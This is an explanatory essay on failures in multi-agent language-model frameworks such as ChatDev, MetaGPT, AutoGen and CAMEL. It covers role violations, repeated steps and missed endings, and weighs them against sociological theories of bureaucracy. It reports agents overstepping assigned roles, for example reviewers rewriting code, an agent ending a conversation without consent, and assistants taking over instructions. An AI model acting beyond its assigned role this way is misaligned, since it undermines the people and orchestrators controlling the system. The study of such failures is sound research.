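# Role violations and repeated steps in multi-agent language-model systems: what failure studies show

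## How role-based frameworks work and which failures are at issue

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which several agents with different jobs work on one task by exchanging written messages. In a well-known example, the agents play the chief executive, programmer, code reviewer and tester of a software company. Usually one language model, called the base model, generates the text for every agent, and the reviewer differs from the programmer mostly in the input the model is given.

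The prompt is the text the model reads, made up of standing instructions, the task and the messages so far. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its initial prompt, the conversation it accumulates and its ability to act on its surroundings, for instance by running a tool. The role specification is the part of the prompt that states the agent's job, its limits and its place among the other agents.

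An orchestrator, which can be another agent or an ordinary program with a fixed sequence, decides whose turn it is. The framework, the software that connects the agents and the orchestrator, logs every message, tool call and result. The log of one run is called a trace. Researchers study failures by reading traces, which is slow because traces can be very long. The first 150 or so that Cemri and colleagues read averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

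### A ChatDev run from request to program

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a software company that starts from a one-line request, such as one for the board game Gomoku. A fixed script takes the request through design, coding and testing, which are divided into five subtasks that always run in the same order. Design is a single subtask. Coding consists of writing the code and then completing it. Testing consists of a review, in which an agent reads the code, and then a system test, in which the program runs.

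In each subtask, an instructor agent sends an instruction, an assistant agent replies with a proposed solution, and the two continue until they agree. Each agent receives a system prompt before the first message, and the exchange then runs by itself. The prompt covers the aim of the subtask, the roles, the available tools, the rules of the exchange, the conditions for ending it and some behaviour to avoid.

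For Gomoku, the design conversation would settle questions such as who the game is for and what the interface looks like. A programmer agent then writes a first version and fills in any placeholders it left. The reviewer comments on the code, the programmer revises it, and they repeat the process. In the runs that Qian and colleagues analysed, the most common subject of these reviews was a method that the programmer had not implemented (34.85% of the discussions). The tester comes last and works from the error messages produced when the program is run. Missing modules accounted for 45.76% of these errors.

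A conversation ends when the two agents agree and the assistant opens its reply with a fixed solution marker. A subtask also stops after two code modifications that change nothing, or after ten rounds. The first condition works only if the base model produces the marker at the right moment, while the other two require only comparing file versions and counting rounds, which don't depend on the model's judgement.

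Within a phase, the agents read the conversation so far. Only the solutions pass to the next phase, so a tester receives the code without the discussion that led to it. Qian and colleagues chose this to avoid overloading the agents with text. But without the earlier reasoning, a later pair may reopen a question that an earlier pair had settled.

Some behavior that looks like a role violation is intentional. During completion, review and testing, the assistant can question the instructor before answering, for example to ask for the exact name of a missing library. Qian and colleagues call this a deliberate "role reversal", and when they removed it, their quality score fell from 0.3953 to 0.3094. Someone who read only that part of a trace would see the assistant steering its instructor and might well mark it as an error.

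This company is the classic version of ChatDev, which the developers now keep on a separate branch. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* (2026), released on 7 January 2026, is a general platform on which users configure their own agents and workflows. The failure studies in which agents play chief executives and programmers concern the classic version.

### Assembly line, toolkit and planner

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organizes a similar company as an assembly line. The agents' prompts contain standard operating procedures, which are a firm's rules for who produces which document and in what form. A Product Manager turns the request into a requirements document, and an Architect turns that into file lists, data structures and interface definitions. A Project Manager then distributes the tasks, an Engineer writes the code and a QA (quality assurance) Engineer writes tests. Each role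 specification has a name, a profile, a goal and constraints.

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents and diagrams, while ChatDev's agents converse. The documents go into a shared pool, where each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs and starts work only when it has everything it depends on. The Engineer also runs its own code against unit tests and retries up to three times, so even in MetaGPT the roles overlap, with both the Engineer and the QA Engineer responsible for testing.

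*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit, now called AG2, for building conversations between agents. Developers define the roles themselves. The standard pair is an assistant, backed by a language model, and a user proxy, which stands in for the human and can run the code the assistant proposes. Each agent replies automatically to any message it receives until a termination condition is met. The assistant's default prompt includes an instruction to send a fixed closing word once all the work is done, and the developer can also cap the number of automatic replies. If the closing word never comes and there is no other stopping rule, the proxy keeps replying. For larger groups, a chat manager picks the next speaker during the conversation.

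*HyperAgent* (2024) concentrates the reasoning in a single agent, the Planner. Three other agents do simpler work for it on an existing codebase: the Navigator searches the code, the Editor changes it, and the Executor reproduces the reported problem and checks the repair. According to Cemri and colleagues, each message from the Planner has separate fields for background and the request, and goes into a queue from which several Navigators or Editors can work in parallel. The roles partly overlap, because the Editor also has a code-search tool.

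The orchestrator is therefore a largely fixed sequence in ChatDev and MetaGPT, an agent in HyperAgent, and whatever the developer chooses in AutoGen. This affects how long agents can repeat the same steps. ChatDev's script moves on after ten rounds regardless of what the agents have written, while a Planner like HyperAgent's can keep issuing the same request unless someone has set a limit.

### What the role specifications contain

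ChatDev's role specifications are looser than the job titles suggest. Cemri and colleagues reprint the original text of five, which all follow nearly the same template. It consists of a job title, a sentence about working at ChatDev and wanting to complete a customer's task, a job description, the task, and an order to use one's expertise to answer the current instruction.

According to the Code Reviewer's job description, the reviewer can help programmers to assess source code for troubleshooting, "fix bugs to increase code quality and robustness", and offer proposals for improvement. This could mean that the reviewer helps programmers fix bugs or that it fixes them itself. On the second reading, a reviewer that rewrites a faulty function is doing its job, and nothing in the description prohibits it from editing code. Whether such editing violates the reviewer's role therefore depends on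 this wording, which Cemri and colleagues later changed in an experiment.

The other four job descriptions are no more precise. The Programmer's lists languages and experience. The Software Test Engineer builds and runs test programs, which is also a kind of programming, and the Chief Technology Officer makes high-level decisions but also takes part in everyday operations. The Chief Executive Officer is described as a decision-maker, leader, manager and executor, but the closing lines of its prompt have it receiving instructions and helping the other agent carry them out. None of the five descriptions specifies any task that the agent must leave to someone else.

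The same looseness affects the example Cemri and colleagues use to introduce role violation, in which a Chief Product Officer agent ended a conversation without the chief executive's consent. That would be a clear breach in a human company, but they report that either agent in ChatDev can close a subtask with the agreed marker, and the chief executive's original prompt does not give it the final say. (The Chief Product Officer's prompt is not among the five prompts.) The charge seems to rest on a hierarchy that the titles imply but the chief executive's prompt does not state.

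### Four failure modes

Cemri and colleagues classify failures using the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes they developed from human readings of traces. Four are most relevant here. The definitions below are shortened from theirs, and the examples are invented.

| Failure mode | Definition in MAST | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the role specification | "Failure to adhere to the defined responsibilities and constraints of an assigned role" | A tester proposes new features for the game and never runs it. |
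| Step repetition | "Unnecessary reiteration of previously completed steps" | A Navigator looks up the same function three times although no file has changed. |
| Task derailment | "Deviation from the intended objective or focus of a given task" | Agents with an order for a currency converter end up planning a travel website. |
| Unawareness of termination conditions | Failure to recognise the criteria that should end the interaction | Two agents agree that every test passes, then exchange thanks for six more rounds. |

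The definition of step repetition covers only unnecessary repeats. MetaGPT's Engineer agent reruns the same tests after every correction, and Hong and colleagues credit that loop with a gain of 5.4 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Someone reading a trace has to know whether anything changed between two similar steps before calling the second one a failure.

Deciding what counts as derailment takes a similar judgement. Qian and colleagues found that ChatDev's agents often suggested features nobody had requested, such as a graphical interface or a harder level of a game, and they consider this a possible benefit. A stricter reader could see the same additions as departures from the task.

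MAST's definition of a role violation compares an agent's behaviour with its own role, whereas *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines role overstepping by comparison with the other agents' roles. In the paper's notation, an agent in role *i* reads a subtask context *x* and its role instruction *Iᵢ*, and produces a stretch of behaviour *τᵢ* = LLM(*x*, *Iᵢ*). The agent oversteps if *τᵢ* includes behaviour that falls within the responsibilities described in another role's instruction, even if *Iᵢ* permits it. The paper's example is a reviewer who modifies code directly, which is overstepping because writing code is in the Programmer's instruction. Under MAST's definition, the same behaviour may not be a violation if the reviewer has ChatDev's original prompt.

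MAST covers agents that fail to do their own work as well as agents that overstep. The tester in the table never runs the game, which would count as a role violation even if it had sent no proposals.

MAST's category names also need careful reading. Role violations, step repetition and missed endings come under "system design issues", and derailment comes under "inter-agent misalignment". A trace records what the agents wrote and did, but it doesn't by itself establish that the system's design was at fault. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that a poor user request or the limits of the base model can also cause an agent to depart from its instructions.

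These failures matter because dividing the work among agents takes much more time and many more tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). In Qian and colleagues' comparison, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, ChatDev took about 148 seconds and 23,000 tokens per program, while GPT-Engineer, a single agent, took about 16 seconds and 7,200 tokens. ChatDev scored higher on quality, 0.3953 against 0.1419, where quality is the product of completeness, executability and closeness to the request.

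The advantage shrank when Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from the prompts. Quality dropped to 0.2212, the largest loss from any component they removed, and the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. They attribute the effect to the loss of particular phrases. A programmer agent whose prompt stated no preference for graphical interfaces defaulted to command-line programs, and a reviewer agent not told to find bugs gave only general comments. The experiment is good evidence that the role text influences the work, but weaker evidence for dividing the work among several agents, since a single agent might have benefited from the same phrases.

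A multi-agent system can also fail when each agent does its own part. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program from ChatDev that went through the review phases and passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but was unusable because it had never been tested against the rules of chess.

Yang and colleagues compared tasks in which an agent overstepped its role with tasks in which none did, using ChatDev with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The tasks with overstepping had quality scores 20.75% lower and took 86.24% longer. But these were different tasks, and a hard task could plausibly cause both the overstepping and the poor program.

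## Four explanations and what each predicts

Traces do not establish why a multi-agent system failed. Decades ago, sociologists had a similar difficulty explaining why some government agencies and companies worked badly even though capable people did their assigned jobs. Some suspected that the division into jobs was itself a cause, because people came to care more about their own part than about its purpose. Dividing work into roles may also explain failures among language-model agents, but this is one explanation among several, and it is useful only if it predicts something the others do not.

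### How a job can displace its purpose

Max Weber's "ideal type" of bureaucracy is based on impersonality, expertise and hierarchy. Robert Merton argued in two articles, published in 1936 and 1940, that such a system has side effects that work against its own aims. The sociologist Crozier describes how this happens in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*. A bureaucracy needs standardised behaviour and imposes discipline to get it. Officials then come to treat obeying the rule as the goal, whatever its original purpose, which Merton called a displacement of goals. They follow procedure mechanically, adapt poorly to the problems they face, and stick together in ways that distance them from the public. The rigidity and conflicts make more control seem necessary, so the organisation adds regulation and the process starts again.

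Crozier objects that if failure leads to more rules, which lead to more failure, the organisation should get steadily worse, and that Merton does not explain why it doesn't.

Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government development agency, gives a partial answer. Selznick examined what happens when an organisation delegates decisions to experts because it wants the decisions made on neutral technical grounds. Specialised work narrows the experts' outlook and makes them more conscious of belonging to a separate group, and outside economic interests push them in the same direction. The resulting trouble seems to call for more specialisation, so a second circle forms. According to Crozier, the Authority limited this by giving outside interests and its own narrow experts a share in policy decisions, and by spreading an ideology among staff at every level that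 secured a minimum of loyalty to the organisation as a whole.

ChatDev's role specifications contain a weak form of that ideology in the sentence about working at ChatDev and wanting to complete the customer's task. One sentence may have little influence compared with the rest of a prompt and several rounds of conversation.

James March and Herbert Simon reached a similar result in 1958, starting instead from the limits of human attention. As Jonaityte and Warglien summarise the argument in *Attention and organizations*, nobody can attend to everything, so an organisation divides the work into tasks that fit one person's span of attention and reduces the links between them. This division makes perception selective, because specialists notice what bears on their task and pursue the subgoal attached to it. In a study from the same year, Simon and a co-author found that industrial executives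 saw the aspects of a situation that related to their own department. Communication channels add to the effect, since they determine what information reaches whom and how much people know about the consequences of their actions.

Merton's official and March and Simon's specialist behave alike, but they should react differently to news that their work is causing damage elsewhere. The specialist may never have heard about the damage, and a memo could correct that. The official has made the rule into the goal and would presumably keep applying it after reading the memo. The distinction matters for language-model agents because an agent's information about the task comes only from its prompt, and the framework determines most of what the prompt contains. If an agent damages the overall task because nobody passed it the relevant message, the fault is in the system's design. An agent shows role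 commitment, meaning that it pursues its role's own goal even where that harms the overall task, only if it had the message and carried on.

### A reviewer who is never satisfied

In an invented example, a customer orders a countdown timer. By the second round of review, the program does everything the customer asked for and passes its tests. The reviewer agent still asks for clearer variable names, then for more comments, then for checks on inputs that no user could enter. The programmer agrees each time, and in round seven one of the changes breaks the pause button. The reviewer then asks for another change. In ChatDev, only the ten-round limit would stop the pair, because the programmer changes something every round.

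On the role-commitment explanation, the reviewer keeps finding faults because that is its job, even when this harms the timer. Jonaityte and Warglien cite evidence that workers on piece rates are less likely to help their colleagues, since a reward for one part of a job draws attention away from the other parts. The reviewer's prompt may have a similar effect if it mentions only one kind of success. If this explanation is right, the reviewer will keep finding faults even after learning that the program was finished and that its own request broke the pause button.

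Now suppose the reviewer's prompt contains instructions to compare the program with the order, approve it if the two match, and leave the code alone. The base model can do this, since it approves when given the timer and the order in a fresh conversation. But after seven rounds of code and suggestions, the reviewer proposes a snooze function or starts rewriting the pause button. This is a weak hold of the role, meaning that the role specification has too little influence on the agent's output compared with everything else in the prompt.

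If the cause is lack of ability, the reviewer misreads a loop in the code, reports a fault that does not exist and asks for a repair. It is doing the assigned job as well as it can, and would approve the timer if it read the code correctly. The simplest way to tell this case from a weak hold of the role is to give the reviewer the same job in a fresh conversation, which would not help if it lacks the ability.

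Finally, the fault may lie in the system's design. The framework might send the test results only to the tester, or accept only a list of changes from a reviewer. A careful human reviewer would also keep sending lists under that second rule. ChatDev has a mild form of the first problem, because the reviewer has to judge the program before the tester runs it in the system test.

Cemri and colleagues attribute disobedience to design, the user's request or the base model. They understandably leave out role commitment, since their list covers only reasons for disobedience. The list also groups a role's weak hold with lack of ability, as limits of the model. Separating the two is useful because they need different fixes. A reminder of the role may fix a weak hold, but it won't teach a reviewer to read loops.

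### What should happen under each explanation

Each prediction below assumes that only one explanation is true and that only one thing changes at a time. Real failures will often have more than one cause.

| Change or observation | Role commitment | Weak hold of the role | Lack of ability | Fault in the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model gets stronger | Failures persist, perhaps grow | Fewer failures, if the model also follows instructions better | Fewer failures | Little change |
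| The framework changes, the model does not | Little change while the role text stays the same | Depends on how long conversations run and how often the role text recurs | Little change, unless the steps get easier | Large change |
| The role prompt gets clearer | More failures if it stresses the duty, fewer if it says when to stop | Fewer failures | Little change | Fewer failures only if the old text left out something necessary |
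| The agent learns that its work harms the task | It carries on | It corrects itself and may slip again | It tries to change course and makes other mistakes | It stops, if the framework allows it |
| Direction of departures | Towards more of its own role's work | Towards other roles, or towards a general assistant's habits | No particular direction, but mostly at hard steps | At the same point in the workflow, whichever model is there |

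Using a stronger base model is the easiest change to make and probably the least informative. It should reduce failures from both weak hold and lack of ability, and "stronger" covers several differences at once, such as better knowledge of programming and better recall of instructions from far back in a conversation. Role commitment gives no firm prediction, because a stronger model might follow the order to find faults more faithfully, or it might better understand that the customer only wanted a timer.

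Comparing two frameworks that run the same model usually does not isolate the effect of their design, because they differ in other ways too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes up a proof by Ao and colleagues from the same year. If two systems differ in the tools their agents have, the text they retrieve or the length of their transcripts, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from better coordination or from more information. The paper therefore separates three layers. The information layer holds the data, tools and retrieved text available to any agent. The coordination layer fixes which agents exist, who may send messages to whom, who decides, and when the work ends. The agent layer is the model with its role prompt.

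The study varies only the coordination layer and keeps the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, prompt template and cap on reply length the same. It also includes predictions, written down in advance, of how each of five arrangements would affect the quality of forecasts on prediction markets. Three of the five came out in the expected direction. The same method applies to the reviewer, though forecasting is quite different from software development. One version of the framework could add the test results to the reviewer's prompt and leave the order of turns alone, while another could change only the order of turns. If the first version fixes the reviewer's failure, the reviewer lacked information, as March and Simon would have guessed. If only the second does, the order of turns was the problem. Comparing ChatDev with MetaGPT could not separate the two explanations, because the systems differ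 in both respects and in their role texts.

The role prompt needs similar care, because a developer can make it clearer in more than one way. If the old prompt already told the reviewer to leave the code alone, and moving that sentence to the end or repeating it every round helps, the improvement points to a weak hold, since the reviewer gained no new information. If the old prompt didn't say who edits the code, as in ChatDev's ambiguous line about fixing bugs, and adding this helps, the improvement points to a gap in the design. Under role commitment, demanding thorough reviews more forcefully should make things worse. Merton's managers do the same thing on a larger scale when they respond to rigidity with more regulation.

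The same ambiguity affects users' requests. Cemri and colleagues report that ChatDev, when asked for a standard Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, wrote a program with a fixed list of words. A more explicit request that ruled out a fixed list produced another one, along with some new errors. They infer that the trouble lies in how the system interprets specifications. They may be right, but the example does not distinguish bad design from lack of ability, because a base model that did not know how to supply daily words without a stored list would have produced the same result however clear the request.

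Telling the reviewer about the damage tests role commitment most directly, but the test is easy to get wrong. The message has to reach the reviewer itself, and the framework has to let the reviewer approve the program or withdraw a request. The message should also report the damage without telling the reviewer to stop, because obeying an order to stop would show only that the reviewer follows the latest instruction. It would help to ask the reviewer what its last request did to the pause button, since a wrong answer suggests that it did not understand. If it answers correctly and then asks for more comments in the code, role commitment becomes the best of the four explanations, though a weak hold remains possible if its prompt contained a plain instruction to approve finished work.

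### Why disobedience and looping point in different directions

An agent's disobedience of its role specification seems at first to be poor evidence of commitment to the role. A reviewer that drops the review and plans new features is neglecting the reviewer's goal. If most role violations in a collection of traces were like this, the sociological explanation would be doubtful, and weak hold or vague role text would fit better.

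If an agent keeps repeating steps that belong to its role, that could be evidence for the commitment explanation. The reviewer that reviews a finished timer eight more times stays within its role, but the repetition harms the overall task.

Neither inference is safe without checking the trace. A role specification can contain both a goal and limits, as MetaGPT's do. A reviewer agent committed to removing faults may rewrite the code itself because that is the fastest way to remove them. This oversteps the role's limits but serves its goal. Disobedience is therefore evidence against commitment only when the agent also abandons the role's goal.

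Looping is the weaker of the two kinds of evidence for role commitment, because all the other explanations also predict it. A reviewer can repeat itself because the record of its earlier review has dropped out of its prompt, because it cannot recognise a finished program, or because no rule ends the exchange. The MAST definition of step repetition covers all of these cases. It also covers an agent that redoes another agent's finished work, which is little evidence of commitment to its own role. A count of repeated steps alone therefore neither supports nor weakens the role-commitment explanation. It would help to record whose steps the agent repeated, what information it had at the time, and whether the repetition served the goal in its role specification.

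### Can a language model be committed to a role?

The sociologists wrote about people, and their ideas may not apply to software. Researchers have already borrowed some ideas from human organisations, however. MetaGPT's standard operating procedures serve the same purpose as discipline in Merton's account, which is to make behaviour predictable. Cemri and colleagues draw on organisation theory directly. They point out that organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the structure is flawed, and they cite research on high-reliability organisations for design principles that prevent such failures. This supports their conjecture that better base models will not be enough. But their argument is about structure and coordination, and it does not depend on agents putting their own job before the task.

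The obvious objection to the stronger, Mertonian claim is that language models have no commitments. In Crozier's reading, the trouble in a bureaucracy comes from people who resist the standardised behaviour imposed on them, and from group solidarity. A reviewer agent has no career and no colleagues in a review department. The same base model usually also writes the programmer's replies, and given a different prompt it would defend the code as readily as it criticises it.

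All of this may be true without affecting the predictions, which concern only behaviour. Anyone can check in a trace whether the reviewer keeps asking for changes when it has the test results and the news about the pause button. The reviewer could do this without any inner attachment. Its prompt contains the instruction to find faults in every round, and after six rounds it also contains six sets of review comments, which probably make a seventh set the most likely continuation. This mechanism is a conjecture, but an ordinary one for a program that continues text. It would also explain why the same model takes the opposite side as soon as it gets the programmer's prompt.

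Role commitment is close to following instructions too literally, but it also predicts which instruction an agent will favour when two conflict. Prompts often contain instructions that can conflict, as ChatDev's do when the job description and the customer's task call for different actions. Even an agent that follows its instructions literally has to favour one of these, and role commitment predicts that it will favour the job description. March and Simon's account rests on a weaker assumption, that each agent sees only part of the whole, which is true by design in most frameworks.

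An earlier draft of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's paper compared coordination between agents to the collective behaviour of animals and other organisms. They dropped the comparison because it did not help the analysis.

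## What framework developers reported

Framework developers were the first to report these failures, in 2023. Many of their reports concern GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced, so the accounts are best read as history.

In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo solve tasks by talking to each other. One copy, the user agent, gives instructions, and the other, the assistant agent, carries them out. In one conversation, the user agent plays a stock trader and the assistant agent plays a Python programmer. Their task is to write a trading bot that reacts to comments on social media. The trader asks for one step at a time, such as importing libraries, and the programmer answers with code. Li and colleagues had the model invent 50 roles for each side and ten tasks for every pair of roles, which produced 25,000 conversations.

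### Four failures in CAMEL

Li and colleagues describe four main problems. They wrote rules into the agents' prompts to prevent these problems, and set conditions under which the program ends a conversation.

| Failure | What happens | Rule in the prompts | Condition that ends the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role flipping | The assistant starts giving instructions and the user follows them | The agents must never flip roles, and the assistant must never instruct the user | The assistant gives an instruction |
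| Repeated instruction | The assistant repeats the user's instruction and does nothing else | None by name; the nearest is the rule that each reply must contain a specific solution | None specific to it |
| "Flake" reply | The assistant promises to do something and doesn't do it | Each reply must open with the word "Solution" and be specific | None specific to it |
| Endless messages | The agents keep thanking each other or saying goodbye | The user must reply with only an end marker once the task is done | The user sends the marker, or gives no instruction for three rounds |

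A cap of 40 messages and the model's limit on text length apply to every conversation.

Role flipping fits Yang and colleagues' definition of role overstepping, because giving instructions is the user agent's job. The endless goodbyes correspond to MAST's missed endings. Repeated instructions, however, differ from step repetition, because an assistant that repeats the order to import the libraries hasn't imported them at all.

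Li and colleagues show that all four failures occurred by printing an example of each, but they do not report how many conversations contained each failure or measure how much each rule helped. They do compare CAMEL's solutions with those gpt-3.5-turbo produced in a single reply. Human raters preferred CAMEL's in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single reply in 10.4%. GPT-4 had first condensed each CAMEL conversation into one final answer, which may itself have improved the result. The comparison also tests the whole method, so it does not show whether the rule against flipping roles had any effect.

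The causes are also uncertain. The assistant's prompt begins with "Never forget", which suggests that Li and colleagues saw role flipping as the model losing track of its role. This weak-hold explanation is plausible because OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo to act as an assistant, so the copy that plays the user has to act against its training. When the other agent gives it an order, its training favours obeying. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

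The endless goodbyes are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues write that in some cases the agents were aware of being in a loop and could not break out of it. This presumably means that the agents wrote that they were repeating themselves and then continued. They resemble the official who keeps applying a rule after learning of the damage, but role commitment explains little here because saying goodbye is not part of a trader's or a programmer's job. The system's design may explain more. If every message automatically triggers a reply, neither agent can end the conversation by writing that it should end. Li and colleagues introduced the end marker to give the user agent a way to end the conversation.

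Another of their rules has the opposite effect and keeps the conversation going. It requires the assistant to end every solution by asking for the next request. Only the user agent can declare the task done, and its prompt forbids it to do so until the assistant's replies have solved the task. If the user agent doesn't recognise that a trading bot is finished, the assistant will keep asking for the next request after every step, and it will be following its prompt if it keeps adding features.

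### Safeguards in ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen

In the ChatDev paper, Qian and colleagues name three of the same problems: role flipping, repeated instructions and "fake replies", the last apparently a variant of CAMEL's "flake replies". They write that agents which simply exchange responses "inevitably" face these problems, but they do not report how often they occurred. Their remedy is CAMEL's prompting method, which they credit to Li and colleagues. The passage shows that a second team took the problems seriously, but it is weak evidence that the problems were common in ChatDev, because the team may have adopted CAMEL's list along with its remedy.

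The two teams disagree about whether the assistant should ask questions. Li and colleagues warn against it because questions can contribute to role flipping. ChatDev uses them as a deliberate safeguard, and quality fell without them. The difference may be that ChatDev's assistant returns to its own role once it has an answer, whereas in the role flipping that Li and colleagues describe, the assistant takes over and the user goes along with it. A rule against all questions would prevent ChatDev's useful exchanges as well as the role flipping.

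MetaGPT's developers changed the form of communication instead. Hong and colleagues describe repeated instructions and endless message loops as known challenges, citing CAMEL and another 2023 paper, and give them as a reason for building MetaGPT around operating procedures. They also mock the small talk in role-playing systems with an example where a product manager says hello and an architect asks about lunch. MetaGPT's fixed documents leave little room for small talk or farewells, and the cap on retries stops the Engineer from repairing its code forever. However, an Architect could still overstep its role by putting a new product requirement in a design document.

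Hong and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which each agent reviews the feedback on previous projects and revises the constraints in its own prompt before starting a new one. The main experiments do not use this mechanism, so they cannot show whether the revised constraints keep agents in their roles or make them more rigid.

Each team compared its complete system with the other's and scored its own higher. Hong and colleagues used seven tasks, and apparently GPT-4, and rated how well the programs ran from 1 to 4. MetaGPT scored 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 and their own quality measure, on which MetaGPT scored 0.1523, less than half of ChatDev's score. The tasks, models and measures all differ, so both results could be correct. Neither team counted role flipping or looping, so the results don't show which safeguard reduced these failures.

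Wu and colleagues are more candid about the limits of prompt rules, noting in the AutoGen paper that language models do not follow every instruction perfectly and that a system therefore needs other mechanisms to catch exceptions. They also found that GPT-4 followed AutoGen's default instructions better than GPT-3.5-turbo. They give no numbers, but the observation fits the prediction that failures should decline with a stronger model when they occur because instructions only weakly constrain the model or because it lacks ability.

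A chess program illustrates why the developers wanted other mechanisms. Two agents play, and a third, the board agent, checks every move and asks for another if it is illegal. When Wu and colleagues removed the board agent and instead instructed the players to make only legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game. The players had the instruction, so its absence cannot have been the cause. It is uncertain whether they overlooked the instruction or lacked the ability to keep track of the board.

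Wu and colleagues also examined repeated errors in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. One agent suggested actions and another carried them out. The pair sometimes got stuck in a loop, for instance because the first agent overlooked that one has to find and pick up an object before examining it. Wu and colleagues added a third agent that supplied such facts whenever errors began to recur. With GPT-3.5-turbo, this improved performance by about 15% on average over 134 tasks.

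Of the safeguards in these papers, this one was tested most directly against looping. The result suggests that the agents looped because they lacked ability, since they repeated a mistake until they received the knowledge to avoid it. But the third agent also interrupted them at the right moment, and a message that only pointed out the repetition might have helped too. Wu and colleagues inspected the outputs for loops, but the 15% refers to task success, not to a reduction in the number of loops.

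### Mathematics in a software company

The AutoGen paper also describes a small case that looks like role commitment, with agents putting their assigned jobs ahead of the task. Wu and colleagues gave mathematics problems to several other systems, with GPT-4 as the base model. MetaGPT, whose agents act as a software company, began to develop software to address the problem and most of the time did not solve it.

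MetaGPT's design is enough to explain this behavior, however. Its workflow ends in code and tests, and no role is assigned to give an answer. Even a talented mathematician in the Architect role would have to produce a system design. Testing whether the agents were committed to building software would require giving them the option to answer directly and seeing whether they took it.

In the same tests, GPT-4 also got stuck in a loop when working alone with a plugin for the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. It kept sending wrong queries until someone stopped it. This happened in one of three trials on a single problem, but it shows that a model can repeat a failed step without another agent influencing it. Looping in a multi-agent system therefore need not come from how the system divides the work.

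### Faults that users reported

Users run frameworks in a wider range of conditions than the original developers did. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) studied issues, the problem reports that users and developers file on GitHub. They collected 22,848 closed issues created before 16 November 2025 from 21 popular and active projects, including AutoGen, MetaGPT, ChatDev and CAMEL.

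Many of these reports did not involve several agents working together, so DeepSeek-R1, a language model, first narrowed them to 2,335. The first author reviewed these by hand, discussed doubtful cases with a colleague, and kept 944. The team then labeled each report with one problem and grouped similar problems into categories.

How the reports were selected affects the percentages. In a trial on 500 random reports, two researchers found 102 relevant ones, while DeepSeek-R1 marked 110. The model and the researchers agreed on 452 of the 500, which implies that the model missed 20 of the 102. The missed reports were mostly ones whose relevance was clear only from context. About one in five reports was relevant in the trial, but the final 944 are only about one in 24 of the whole collection, so the final selection was probably much stricter.

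Role issues account for 36 of the 944 reports (3.8%), with 30 about errors in assigning roles and six about wrong role labels. Rehman and colleagues illustrate the assignment errors with a report about CAMEL, in which the system received insufficient compatibility scores for the user role and could not proceed. Work never started, so no agent abandoned its job.

The example of a wrong label comes from AutoGen. In a group chat, the framework recorded messages from the user proxy, the human's stand-in, as messages from the assistant. "Role" here means the tag that identifies a message's sender as user or assistant, not a job such as programmer or reviewer. The conversation ran correctly, and only the record was wrong. In most of the 36 reports, the software seems to have assigned or recorded a role incorrectly, so these reports are poor evidence that agents departed from role specifications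 they had received.

A software fault can produce what looks like a role violation. A user of the toolkit Adk-python reported that incorrect role assignment led to a misinterpretation of the context, and an AutoGen user asked why an agent could use another agent's tools. Rehman and colleagues count the first as a communication issue and the second as a tool issue. Someone who read only the trace might call the second case role overstepping, but it happened because the group shared its context, which made one agent's tools available to the others.

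Loops also appear in other categories. Rehman and colleagues place endless execution and failures to stop under orchestration and execution, the largest category, with 22.0% of the reports. They attribute such loops to missing stopping rules, weak control or poor coordination. In one case from the framework PraisonAI, tasks running in parallel kept repeating, and the agent that should have combined their results never started. An AutoGen group chat that kept calling on every available agent after one had produced an output is classified as a performance issue.

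The 3.8% is therefore a share of reports about several kinds of problem, including feature requests, and cannot be used to estimate how often agents violate their roles. ChatDev contributed only six of the 944. People also choose what to report. A user whose group chat crashes will probably tell the developers, but one whose reviewer agent rewrites a function may change the prompt and try again.

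## What human readers found in the traces

When one agent does another agent's job, the system usually produces no error message, so someone has to read the trace to notice. Cemri and colleagues read far more traces than the framework developers had, and several later studies of role violation start from their definitions.

### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

Six expert readers began by going through about 150 traces from five frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AG2 and AppWorld (where agents operate simulated versions of everyday apps). The agents ran on 2024 models such as GPT-4o. The team chose the traces for variety, which is a good way to find many kinds of failure, but it means the traces can't show how common each kind is.

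The readers used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without preset categories. A reader who noticed a Planner sending the same request twice would write a short description of it, compare it with descriptions from other traces, and merge those that seemed to concern the same problem. The team continued until further traces revealed no new kinds of problem. If the readers had started from CAMEL's four failures, they would have looked for role flipping and endless goodbyes, and might have missed an agent withholding useful information.

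The drawback is that someone has to decide which descriptions concern the same problem, and six other readers might decide differently. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents a method that builds a separate list of failure modes for each system from its traces. The paper avoids the word "infer" for this process because there is no correct list to discover. On this view, MAST is one useful way of dividing up the failures rather than the true list, though readers can still ask whether people apply it consistently.

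Three annotators tested how consistently they labelled failures over three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled five traces, marking each failure mode as present or absent, and then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa.

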